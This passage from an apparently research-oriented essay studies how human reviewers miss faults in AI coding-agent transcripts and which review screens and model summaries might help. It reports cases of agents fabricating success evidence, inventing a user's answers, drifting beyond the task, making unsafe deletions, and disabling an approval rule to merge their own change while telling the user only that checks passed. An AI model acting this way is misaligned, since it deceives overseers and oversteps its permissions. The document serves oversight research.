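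This prediction is only moderate because people remember meaning well, and to someone who knows the server, the wrong folder changes the meaning. Reviewers should therefore do worst with unfamiliar names that look alike. They also need to remember what the target was supposed to be. Zhao and colleagues had a language model read the beginnings of runs and judge whether each run had already gone irreversibly wrong. The model caught 18.2% of the runs that had gone wrong when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the main requirements. For errors where the agent had ignored a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. A reviewer who has forgotten the details of the task may be in much the same position as the model given only the name.

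### Reports that conflict with the log

Some conflicts between a report and a log are easy to check. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent added four items to a to-do list and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14, but anyone who counts the files will get ten. In a harder case, the agent reported that a fix was "already on" a pull request, but the project had merged that request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the times of two events that each look normal.

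A report that contains one false claim often contains others. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 162 reports, and 100 of those reports had at least two. A reviewer who finds one should therefore check the report's other claims against the log, even those they remember it supporting.

Agents' reports on failed work need particular care. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated evidence to claim success in 26% of failed runs, and that 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer succeed. The tasks were difficult tests, so the rate may be lower elsewhere.

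The measurement of 8,600 transcripts includes a case in which an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent wrote down sixteen specific decisions anyway and presented them as the user's own. The user objected because they knew they hadn't been asked anything. An outside reviewer wouldn't have that memory, so they would have to notice the blank replies in the log to catch the problem.

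The prediction is strongest for claims like "All tests pass" in the shop run, which no line in the log contradicts.

### Gradual drift

Suppose the agent in the shop run removes the double discount and tidies the discount function while it has the file open. It moves the function to a new file, then updates the other places that use it, including the refund page. That page rounds prices differently, so the agent changes the rounding to match. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but customers now get different refunds, which the developer never asked for.

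Real agents sometimes expand tasks. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* describes a case in which a developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column be empty, and the agent turned it into a full migration. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the annotating model labelled drift in 36 of 95 failed runs, but that label describes how the error developed, not whether a reader would notice it.

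Wang and colleagues also compared the model's annotations with earlier judgements by people, who had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. The model placed the start of the trouble earlier than they did in 37 of those runs, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption. This doesn't show that the people missed anything, because they had looked for the step whose correction would have saved the run, while the model looked for the first step that led to the failure.

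If the prediction is right, reviewers will accept a large expansion of the task more often when it happens in ten small steps than in one jump. They may well remember that the agent changed the refund page, since the transcript contains plenty of text about that work, but forget that nobody requested it. If so, rereading the original instruction before giving a verdict should prevent many of the errors.

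### One faulty run among many

Evaluators often have to read many attempts at the same task. Zhao and colleagues, for example, ran 21 combinations of model and software on each of 89 tasks. Two people annotated every failed run and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels). This suggests people can avoid confusing similar runs when they have the full record open. However, both annotators started from the same draft written by a language model, which may partly explain their agreement.

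A reviewer working from memory could blame a good run for something that happened in the faulty one, or credit the faulty run with a step from a good one. The second mistake is worse because it hides the fault.

Faulty runs may occur close together. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found that if a session contained a problem, the next session on the same project had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without problems. The same kind of problem also tended to recur. A reviewer who finds a fault in one run therefore has good reason to reopen the runs just before and after it, even if they remember those runs as clean.

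### Flagrant acts

An unusual action may look routine in the log, which would make it harder to remember. A safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) flagged 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required. Three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. Many came late in a long run, when agents were deleting files to free up resources. A reviewer could easily mistake such a deletion for routine cleanup.

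A reviewer can also need knowledge to recognise a flagrant act. In one of the 8,600 transcripts, a project required a colleague's approval before anybody could change its main code. The agent switched off this rule, merged its own change and switched the rule back on. It told the user only that the automatic checks had passed and that it was merging. A reviewer who understood the agent's commands would probably remember them for a long time, but one who did not might see only routine changes to settings.

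A dangerous action that happens to cause no trouble during the run may also be less memorable, like the harmless errors in Bower's stories.

Reviewers also miss misbehaviour in the parts of a transcript they never read. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they looked at little of an agent's work unless something had stopped working. A reviewer like that is likely to miss even the most memorable act if nothing breaks.

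### Separating memory from a tendency to say yes

A reviewer who claims to have seen every expected step will usually be right, because agents usually take those steps. To find out how well reviewers remember a log, researchers have to compare the reviewers' answers about steps that were in it with their answers about steps that were not. Researchers can do this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use in many studies of recognition.

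A hit is a "yes, I saw it" to a step that was in the log. A false alarm is a "yes" to a step that was not. The term can be confusing here, because a false alarm about a safeguard means that the reviewer has missed a fault. The measure of how well people tell the two apart is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If people say yes equally often to both kinds of step, d′ is 0. Higher values mean better discrimination.

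The response criterion, c, measures how readily people say yes overall:

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A value of 0 means no leaning either way, a negative value means a tendency to say yes, and a positive value means a tendency to say no. The percentages below are invented.

| Type of step | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90% | 60% | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
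| Unusual | 85% | 10% | 1.04 | −1.28 | 2.32 | 0.12 |

These reviewers are much worse at telling which typical steps the log contained, although they recognise slightly more of the typical steps that were in it. A test that asked only about steps in the log would therefore wrongly suggest that they remember typical steps better.

Overall accuracy would hide this problem too. Suppose agents run the tests in 950 of 1,000 runs. Reviewers with the rates in the first row would correctly remember the tests in 855 of those runs and falsely remember them in 30 of the other 50. They would be right 87.5% of the time but miss most of the skipped tests, while someone who always said yes without reading anything would be right 95% of the time.

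The two measures also help show what a safeguard does. If a warning lowers hits for typical steps from 90% to 75% and false alarms from 60% to 36%, d′ is still 1.03, so the reviewers' memories are no better. But c moves from −0.77 to −0.16, which means they have become more doubtful about every step, including real ones. With a closed log, they make fewer false alarms but fail to recognise more real steps. The extra doubt could be very useful if the log is open, because each doubtful answer can prompt a quick search.

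These formulas assume that how familiar a step feels varies by the same amount for real and absent steps, which is often untrue in recognition experiments. Researchers can check the assumption by asking people how confident they are in each answer.

### An experiment that could refute the predictions

Researchers could ask people who regularly review code to read eight agent runs, each about 150 steps long and based on real work. Every run would have two versions, and each reviewer would read only one of them. For example, one version of the shop run would include a test command and its result, and the other would leave both out. The same question about the tests would then measure hits in the half of reviewers who saw the test and false alarms in the rest. Researchers could do the same with an unusual step, such as a change to who can open the customer database.

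The reviewers would be in six groups. Three groups could consult the log while reaching their verdict, and the other three would lose access to it beforehand. Within each set of three, one group would read the agent's report before the log, one would read it afterwards, and one would not get a report. Every report would include the claim that all tests passed, whether or not the log contained a test run.

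Software would record which lines were on each reviewer's screen and for how long. Without that record, nobody could tell whether a reviewer had forgotten a deletion or had never scrolled to it. Eye-tracking would also be useful for some of the reviewers, because they may not read every line on their screens.

Reviewers should not be able to run the code. In a controlled study for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants had a web browser, and many did the agent's task themselves. That is a sensible way to check an agent's work, but it would reveal little about the reviewers' memory.

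After the last verdict, the log would close for everyone and the reviewers would take a recognition test that they had not expected. It would mix three kinds of item:

- stated steps, which were in the log;
- unstated typical steps, which belong to the script but were not in the log;
- false steps, which were not in the log and do not belong to the script.

Reviewers would say whether they saw each step in the log and how sure they were. If they believed a step had happened but did not remember seeing it, they would say whether the report had mentioned it or they had inferred it. Their answers about the false steps would show how often they say yes regardless of what they saw.

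Two predictions need extra comparisons. To test for confusion between runs, half of the reviewers would read eight attempts at one task, and half would read one attempt at each of eight tasks. To test for drift, some reviewers would see a task expand in small steps, while others would see the same expansion all at once. These tests might be easier to run as separate experiments.

| Misbehaviour | Result that would count against the prediction |
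|---|---|
| Skipped safeguard | Reviewers claim to have seen the missing test no more often than they claim to have seen false steps |
| Wrong target or scope | Reviewers reject a wrong folder name as reliably as they reject a wrong kind of action |
| Report that conflicts with the log | Reviewers falsely remember the test as often without a report as after reading one |
| Gradual drift | Reviewers object to the expanded task equally often, however gradually it grew |
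| One faulty run among many | Reviewers match faults to the right runs equally well after similar runs and different ones |
| Flagrant act | Among reviewers who had the relevant lines on screen, d′ is no higher for unusual steps than for typical ones |

Suppose 60% of people who read the report last falsely remember the test, compared with 40% of those who get no report. With one question per person, the experiment would need nearly 100 people in each of these two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking everyone about several runs would reduce that number.

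The verdicts would help show how much these memory errors matter. If reviewers approve far more untested runs when the log is closed, memory is probably causing wrong verdicts that an open log can prevent. If having the log open makes no difference, the screen recordings should help explain why. Reviewers who never went back to it may have felt sure they remembered seeing a test. Those who went back to the right lines and still approved the run probably had a different problem, such as not knowing what a test command looks like.

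## Review screens that keep the evidence in view

Reviewers can use an open log to avoid memory errors only if they can find the right line, and checking a long run can take longer than doing the task by hand. Designers have therefore tried screens that put the evidence for a claim next to the claim, so that reviewers have less to find and remember.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, describe three studies of such screens. All three used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web, runs code and edits files. Its usual screen lists the agent's plan, its actions and short summaries of them on one side, and shows browser screenshots on the other.

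### Errors that people missed

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm each gave the agent three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan and take over the browser. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in one of nine for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes and ten of twelve for the aquarium.

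Some participants saw a problem and let it pass, including one who noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said "I'm just gonna trust it". Others saw nothing wrong. In six aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed on-screen text saying that the agent had added three items, although the basket held two.

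Most participants found the record too long or repetitive. One said that if they didn't check something immediately, it was hard to go back to it.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with underlined phrases. The third display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. For a Friday train fare, one requirement would be that the agent searched for Friday trains, while one assumption about a museum membership was that the family would bring no guests. In every display, clicking an item opened a screenshot with the evidence highlighted, and the full record stayed available.

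Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 |

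Each display had its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, and the researchers decided during the study for which tasks that answer was correct. The times include time spent thinking aloud.

### Why a "reasonable" process reassured people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that the process looked "quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. They were judging the agent's approach, but the errors were often in how it carried out a single step. A flowchart of the aquarium task could show the agent finding the prices, working out the cost of daily tickets for four visits and subtracting the cost of the passes. This method is correct, but the flowchart would look the same if the agent had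 guessed one of the prices.

Scripts affect memory in a similar way. When a process matches what the reviewer would have done, all the expected steps are there, so nothing prompts a closer look. The shop run would look reasonable in a flowchart too, because the agent found the fault, removed it, added a test and saved the change.

Displayed evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others had several screenshots for one point and did not look at them all.

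But hiding the process is not a good solution, because participants also used it to find errors. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, as the task required. The requirements list made such reasoning harder because it separated each piece of evidence from the steps around it. Participants using the list went back to the full record eight times, compared with four with the flowchart and two with the citations.

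### A faster screen that caught no more errors

The third study combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this screen and four with the usual one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

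| Measure | Usual screen | New screen | Effect size, g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of 24 errors with each screen. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that people had rejected with the usual screen. The new screen did not help people find more errors. It may have helped them find errors sooner, although the interval for that effect includes zero.

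The rise in confidence is more worrying, though it rests on only 11 missed errors with each screen. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks caused it. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met still got one. An automatic version could easily have the same flaw.

Participants often checked parts with a clear answer, such as sums, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. A reviewer of the shop run has a similar difficulty, because each line in the log is accurate and the error is that a line is missing.

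The record stayed open throughout, and the researchers did not test what anyone remembered. Their results show how a screen affects checking, but its effect on memory is still an inference.

### Seven designs and the errors they target

| Design | Memory failure it targets | Tested on people reviewing agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Link each claim to log entries | Forgetting exact details, or where they came from | Yes, in small studies of web agents |
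| Mark outcome claims that no action verified | Inferring an action from its reported result | No |
| Align planned steps with executed ones | Remembering a planned step as done, or not noticing drift | No |
| List the expected steps before reading | Remembering a typical step that the agent skipped | No |
| Open the relevant entry before a verdict | Relying on a confident false memory | No |
| Divide the log at natural breaks | Keeping only a vague gist of a long run | No |
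| Delay the final report | Remembering the report's version as the log's | No |

The studies of links measured checking, not memory, so nobody has tested any of these designs against the memory failure it targets.

### Linking claims to log entries

Links between an agent's claims and the supporting evidence let a reviewer look up a file name instead of remembering it, and see whether a detail came from the log or from the agent's commentary. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that draws these links as a graph. A reviewer starts from a claim in the agent's final message and follows the lines back to the commands, files and checks that support it.

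In one example, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a widely used code library. After the function's tests passed, the agent wrote extra code to handle missing locations and ran tests again. In its final message, it mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which run had checked which part of the code. A reviewer who remembered only that "the tests passed" could not have told the two runs apart.

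LEDGER copies the original record by fixed rules, but a language model groups the entries and selects those that support a claim. Kim and colleagues warn that the groupings and selections can be incomplete or wrong, so the screen also gives access to the original record. They demonstrated the system on two runs and did not test it with users.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, ran a user test with an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. They first examined 96 runs and found that only about three of the twelve steps in an average run were needed to check the answer. Their system picks out the web pages the answer came from, reopens them with the agent's search settings in place, and highlights the relevant parts.

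Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with a screen that showed the answer and ordinary links to its sources. Both screens included a list of the agent's steps. When people submitted a correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. They were right 82.1% of the time with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, which is not a reliable difference. When the agent's answer was wrong, they ended with the right one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it.

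As in the third Microsoft study, participants worked faster and felt more confident but were not reliably more accurate. Some checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right.

HANSEL also leaves things out. Its language model has instructions to drop abandoned plans and blocked pages, which don't support the answer. Someone judging the agent's behaviour may need those parts, for example to see whether the agent tried to get past a login page. The model missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence.

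Another approach is to link an agent's decision to similar past runs that went well. *HCI-EDM* (2026) reports higher trust and faster understanding with such links, but the overseers were simulated, so these results give no evidence about human readers.

### Marking outcome claims that no action verified

A link can support "I added a test", because one command did that. "All tests pass" needs a link to an action that checked the result. Under the proposal by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich to mark outcome claims that have no such action, the shop run's final report might appear like this:

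| Claim | Log entry | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "I fixed the double discount" | Step 6 deletes the second discount | Change found, but no check of the result |
| "and added a test for it" | Step 8 adds a test | Action found |
| "All tests pass" | None | No test command found |

The last row shows that an action is missing. Without it, the reviewer may infer from the reported result that a test run took place, much as viewers inferred a kick from the flight of a ball. HANSEL can expose a similar gap. In one run, an agent asked to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia answered from general knowledge without finding a supporting page, so a reviewer would see an empty list of evidence.

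The main risk is that reviewers will assume an unmarked claim has been verified. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge claims, and it accepted more than half of the unsupported claims in their check. A screen relying on that model would have left those claims unmarked.

A fixed rule that searches for known test commands should be more dependable in the shop example, but it could miss an unusual way of running the tests or count a run from before the last code change. So "No test command found" is better wording than "false", and a green tick should appear only after somebody has opened the entry.

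### Aligning the plan with the log

Reviewers who read an agent's plan may later remember a planned step as one the agent took. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing which planned steps have a matching action in the log and which actions were not in the plan. If the shop agent had planned to run the tests but never ran them, that step would have no action beside it. In a run that drifted from its task, an edit to the refund page would stand out because it matched no planned step.

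The list of unplanned actions could be very long. In the coding sessions the two researchers studied, 87% of actions on average had no counterpart in the plan, largely because logs are much longer than plans. A useful screen would probably have to hide routine file reading and show only unplanned changes. It would also have to match actual commands, since comparing only broad action types can lead it to count saving the code as running the tests.

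Departing from the plan is a poor sign of trouble, since how far an agent strayed did not predict whether the developer later changed its code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore advise against using the plan as a checklist. Also, the agent wrote the plan, so if it never planned to run the tests, aligning the plan with the log will not reveal that they are missing.

### Listing the expected steps before reading

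A reviewer can avoid that last problem by writing the list. A developer who knows the task might write the first column of this table before opening the log of the shop run, then fill in the second while reading.

| Expected step | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Find every use of the discount function | Step 3 |
| Remove the second discount | Step 6 |
| Run the tests after the last change | |
| Save the change | Step 9 |
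| Anything not on this list | Step 8, adds a test |

Here the developer uses their script for a code change to decide what to ask, not to supply the answers. The blank cell shows them that a step is missing before they can falsely remember it happening.

Nobody has tested this on reviewers of agents. The closest example is Microsoft's display of requirements and assumptions, which had the highest accuracy in the second study, but the researchers wrote the requirements and their tasks were not balanced. Checklists helped auditors remember the items on them, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show how well auditors remember items that aren't on the checklist.

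The list could also cause the error it is meant to prevent. A reviewer who writes "run the tests" on Monday may remember the phrase on Thursday and think it came from the log. Requiring a step number beside each item reduces that risk, because a blank cell clearly shows that no step has been recorded. The last row is for actions that nobody would think to list, such as switching off an approval rule.

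### Opening the entry before giving a verdict

Reviewers are least likely to check the answers they feel sure of, so a screen could require them to open the log entry for the test run before they can enter "the tests ran". If there is no entry, the screen could show the empty result of a search for test commands.

Researchers call such an obstacle a cognitive forcing function: it interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think before continuing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research on single decisions. In that research, withholding an AI system's advice, or making people commit to a judgement before seeing it, reduced their reliance on wrong advice more consistently than explanations did. But three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in a study where 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

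*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forced questions on longer work. The 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth answered no questions.

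People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes, but not reliably less often than those who were given no questions. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group without questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). They still recommend questions about assumptions, but these conflicting analyses only weakly support that advice.

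Requiring reviewers to open a log entry is a narrower demand than requiring them to answer questions about a plan, so it might work better. But reviewers could also get into the habit of opening and closing the entry without reading it. Ghosh and colleagues note that in earlier research, the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating. A team could limit the requirement to a few claims where a mistake would have serious consequences.

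### Dividing the log at natural breaks

People divide continuous activity into events and tend to remember the boundaries between events well. According to *Different kinds of causality in event cognition*, a boundary can come from a change of place, time, people or goals. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* notes that readers also often see a boundary where the situation in a story changes, such as when a character moves. In an agent's log, equivalent points might be a move from a practice copy to a live database, or the moment the agent gives up on one method and tries another.

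*Effects of cues to event segmentation on subsequent memory* (Gold, Zacks and Flores, 2017) tested whether drawing attention to the boundaries between events improves memory. The study used three films, each five to six minutes long, of somebody making breakfast, preparing for a party or planting window boxes. In one version of each film, the picture slowed and froze for a second at boundaries that earlier viewers had marked, while a bell rang and an arrow pointed to an object. Afterwards, people saw still pictures of the same moments.

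In the first experiment, with 98 younger and older adults, people recalled 37% of the actions at boundaries when the film had these cues and 27% when it did not. In the second, with 80 people, the film had no arrows and everyone got some form of review. People recalled 36% with the cues and 28% without them. Cues in the middle of events helped less. People remembered actions that had no cue in any version no better when the film had cues elsewhere, so the cues improved memory only for the moments they marked.

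*Cueing natural event boundaries improves memory in people with post-traumatic stress disorder* (Pitts, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2023) used the same films with 74 people who had experienced trauma, about half of whom had the disorder. Participants recalled 29% of all actions when cues came at event boundaries, 26% when cues came in the middle of events and 25% with no cues.

There is also some evidence from language. In *How the brain segments experience*, Zogaj, Bader and Mecklinger (2026) played people spoken stories and found that listeners remembered a word better when it signalled an unpredictable action that began a new event. But the researchers did not add breaks to the stories, so the study doesn't show that dividing up a text would help.

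None of these people read agent logs. The film studies also measured omissions more than false details, and Pitts and colleagues mention that accounts of the films rarely contained anything false. Breaks might therefore help a reviewer remember that the agent moved to the live database at step 40, but not stop the reviewer from falsely remembering a test run.

Headings could even encourage a false memory. Steps 7 and 8 of the shop run open the test file and add a test, so a program might put them under "Testing". A reviewer who later remembered that heading, followed by a successful ending, would have good reason to believe the tests ran. In the earlier experiment with summaries of everyday activities, people made the most false recognitions after seeing both the turning points and the overall ending. "Adds a test" would be a safer heading because it describes what the log shows.

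Badly placed breaks may also harm memory. Gold and colleagues describe an earlier study that inserted advertisements into a detective programme. Memory improved when the advertisements came between events and got worse when they interrupted one. A screen that starts a new page every fifty steps would interrupt many events.

### Delaying the final report

The simplest way to stop a wrong report from changing a reviewer's memory of the log is to hide the report until they have read the log and taken notes. The screen could then reveal the report one claim at a time, with the log still open beside it. In the shop run, the developer would already have noted that no tests ran before step 9 saved the change, so they could see that "All tests pass" conflicts with their note.

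Research on withholding AI advice offers some indirect support for delaying an agent's report, but no study has tested how such a delay affects what reviewers remember. A delay also means that reviewers start without the claims that would guide their search, so the best reading order remains uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that people using HANSEL went straight from the agent's answer to the evidence in 54 of 56 cases. Without an answer to check, they would have had to decide for themselves which pages mattered.

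Many developers currently read only the agent's report, and a screen that hides it might lead them to skim the log or approve the work unread. Hiding the report may also not be enough, since the agent may have made the same claims earlier in the run. The screen would have to hide those claims too, while keeping the commands and their results visible.

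## Summaries written by a separate model

A reviewer can have a second language model summarise the transcript or answer questions about it, instead of relying on the agent's own report. This is useful because a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), according to Transluce, a research lab that makes a tool for this work. But a reviewer who reads only the second model's account will remember that account, not the transcript. Errors in the account could distort their memory much as errors in the agent's final report could.

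There are four main designs. Nobody appears to have tested how they affect reviewers' memories, so the last two columns below are inferences from experiments on other readers.

| Design | What it leaves out | What the reviewer can check | Memory error it may reduce | Memory error it may add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free summary of the whole run | Most details, and often the source of each claim | Very little, unless the summary cites steps | Forgetting the overall course of the run | Remembering the summary's claims as part of the log |
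| Summaries of segments, combined into one | Connections between distant steps | Each segment's summary, then the segment itself | Forgetting the early part of a long run | Remembering a neater sequence of stages than the log contains |
| Excerpts in the original words | Everything outside the excerpts | The exact wording of each excerpt | Forgetting names and numbers | Filling the gaps between excerpts with usual steps |
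| Fixed questions with supporting lines | Anything that nobody asked about | Whether the cited lines support the answer | Remembering a usual step that the agent skipped | Forgetting unusual acts that no question covers |

### A free summary of the shop run

The simplest design asks a model to summarise the run. For the shop transcript, it might write this invented summary:

> The agent traced the double discount to the checkout file and removed it. It added a test for changed addresses, confirmed that all tests pass, and saved the change.

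Only the claim that the tests passed is wrong. The summary takes it from the agent's final report but lists it with facts from the log, without noting the different source. It also puts the tests before the save, where they usually come. A developer who would have doubted the agent's report may well believe the summary because a different model wrote it.

A summary that repeated an agent's false claim would seem to confirm it. For example, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes agents that falsely claimed approval from review agents.

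A summary that relies on the agent's commentary will also miss what the agent ignored. In 41 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent's input contained evidence against the error, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

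### Summaries of summaries

A program might divide the transcript of a 300-step run into six segments, have a model summarise each one, and then have it combine the summaries. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of the documentation for its tool Docent, similarly recommends summarising each transcript in a large collection and then grouping the summaries.

The second round of summarizing cannot recover details lost in the first. Suppose again that an agent connects to the live customer database at step 40 and empties a table at step 300. The first segment's summary might include only that the agent "connected to the database", and the last segment's summary only that it "cleared an old table". Both are accurate, but a model that combines them cannot infer that the agent deleted live data.

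Tracing a claim back to the log also takes longer. Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that each stage of an analysis can cite only the material passed directly into it, not the sources that earlier stages cited. The reviewer can still trace a claim, but only by opening the intermediate summaries.

Inspect Scout, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, also divides long transcripts. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, it applies the same question to each segment separately and then combines the answers. The combined answer can be yes if any segment's answer was yes, the majority answer, or a synthesis written by a model.

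The right rule depends on the question. For "Did the agent delete customer data?", a majority rule would give the wrong answer if five segments are harmless and one contains the deletion. The "any" rule works there, but it can fail for "Did the agent run the tests after its last change?" A middle segment may show a change followed by a test run and produce a yes, even though the agent later changed the code again without rerunning the tests.

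### Excerpts in the original words

A program can also show the reviewer part of the transcript unchanged. For example, Docent can select the last five messages of a run, or three messages on either side of the first error. The messages keep their original numbers, so the reviewer can find them in the full record. The excerpt also keeps exact names such as "customers_live", which a summary might replace with "the database".

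The last five steps of the shop run include the repair, the new test, the save and the final report, but no test command. That would be enough to raise doubt about whether the agent ran the tests. But in a longer run, the agent might have run them twenty steps earlier, and the last five messages would not show whether it had.

Excerpts may also encourage reviewers to fill in the steps between them, as people did with the shortened videos of everyday activities. The risk is probably greatest when a tool shows only an agent's main actions and final message. Marking each gap with the number of missing steps might help, though nobody seems to have tested this.

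### Fixed questions with supporting lines

A reviewer can have a model answer the same questions about every transcript instead of asking it for a summary. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* explains how Inspect Scout does this. The program numbers the messages and gives them to a model with a question, such as whether the agent refused the request. The model has to explain its answer, cite message numbers and finish with yes or no. The program then stores the answer and explanation with links to the cited messages.

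For the shop run, the results might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Supporting lines |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent run the tests after its last change to the code? | No | Step 8 makes the last change and step 9 saves it; no step runs the tests |
| Does the log support every result in the final report? | No | Step 10 reports that the tests pass; no step runs them |
| Did the agent edit any file unrelated to the task? | No | Steps 6 and 8 contain the only edits |

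If the model had wrongly answered "yes" to the first question and cited step 10, the developer could see that the model's only evidence was the agent's own report. A correct "no" is harder to confirm because the developer would need to search the log for a test command.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) offers a ready-made set of questions for reviewing customer-service agents. It asks a model to look for errors such as skipping a required step, like checking whether a customer is eligible for a refund, or making a claim that nothing in the record supports. It compares a judge that sees every step with one that sees only the customer's goal and the agent's answer. The second kind of judge could not find the missing test in the shop run.

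Transluce has found that model judges interpret criteria literally and that behaviour such as cheating is easier to recognise than to define, so the wording of a question matters. "Did the agent use the test file?" would get a correct but useless yes, since the agent opened it in step 7.

The model's input also needs to include the rules it checks the agent against. Inspect Scout leaves out system messages by default, and these often contain an agent's standing instructions. If the shop's instruction never to save untested code were in a system message, the model would not detect that the agent had broken it unless the developer changed this setting.

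### How accurate are the summaries?

No one appears to have directly measured how well current models summarise other agents' runs. The closest evidence comes from summaries of research and from summaries that agents write for themselves.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared models' summaries of abstracts and articles with the original texts and with digests by experts. The models tended to overgeneralise. One common form of this is a generic, a broad claim with no stated limits, such as "the drug helps patients" when it helped some patients in one trial. A summary of five agent runs could make the same mistake by stating that "the agent tests its changes" when it did so in only four.

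Newer models may still tend to overgeneralise. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions and generics more highly than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them. The study measured ratings and stated preferences, not how often the model's summaries overgeneralise.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that people often prefer models' summaries to human ones, and that some studies found fewer invented claims in the models' summaries. It cautions that models used as graders can favour their own output, and that the order in which the summaries are presented can affect their grades. A summary with no invented claims can still omit a line that the reviewer needs.

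*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies a case closer to transcript review. An agent on a long task may summarize its work so far and continue from the summary, without most of the earlier history. The study checked these summaries for statements about permissions or requirements that contradicted the record. Two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2–2.4% of summaries and an invented permission in 0.1–1.3%. They read only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

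Those rates are low, but a single invented permission can do a lot of harm. If a summary wrongly states that the shop's manager has approved deletions, the agent may delete records, and a reviewer may take the summary as proof of approval. Inspect Scout normally also gives the scanning model the history from before such summaries. One setting keeps only the last part, so the agent's own summary replaces much of the log.

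### What scanning has found

The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. Staff read a sample of failed runs, measured the transcripts and searched them for particular phrases. They then had GPT-4.1 check a subset for statements such as "the task can't be solved."

In about 30% of one model's transcripts, 95% of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." From its score alone, reviewers might have thought it couldn't solve those tasks, when it had not tried. Message counts and a phrase search were enough to find these refusals. The separate language model was more useful for finding agents that gave up without openly refusing, for example by asking for more information or giving the user instructions.

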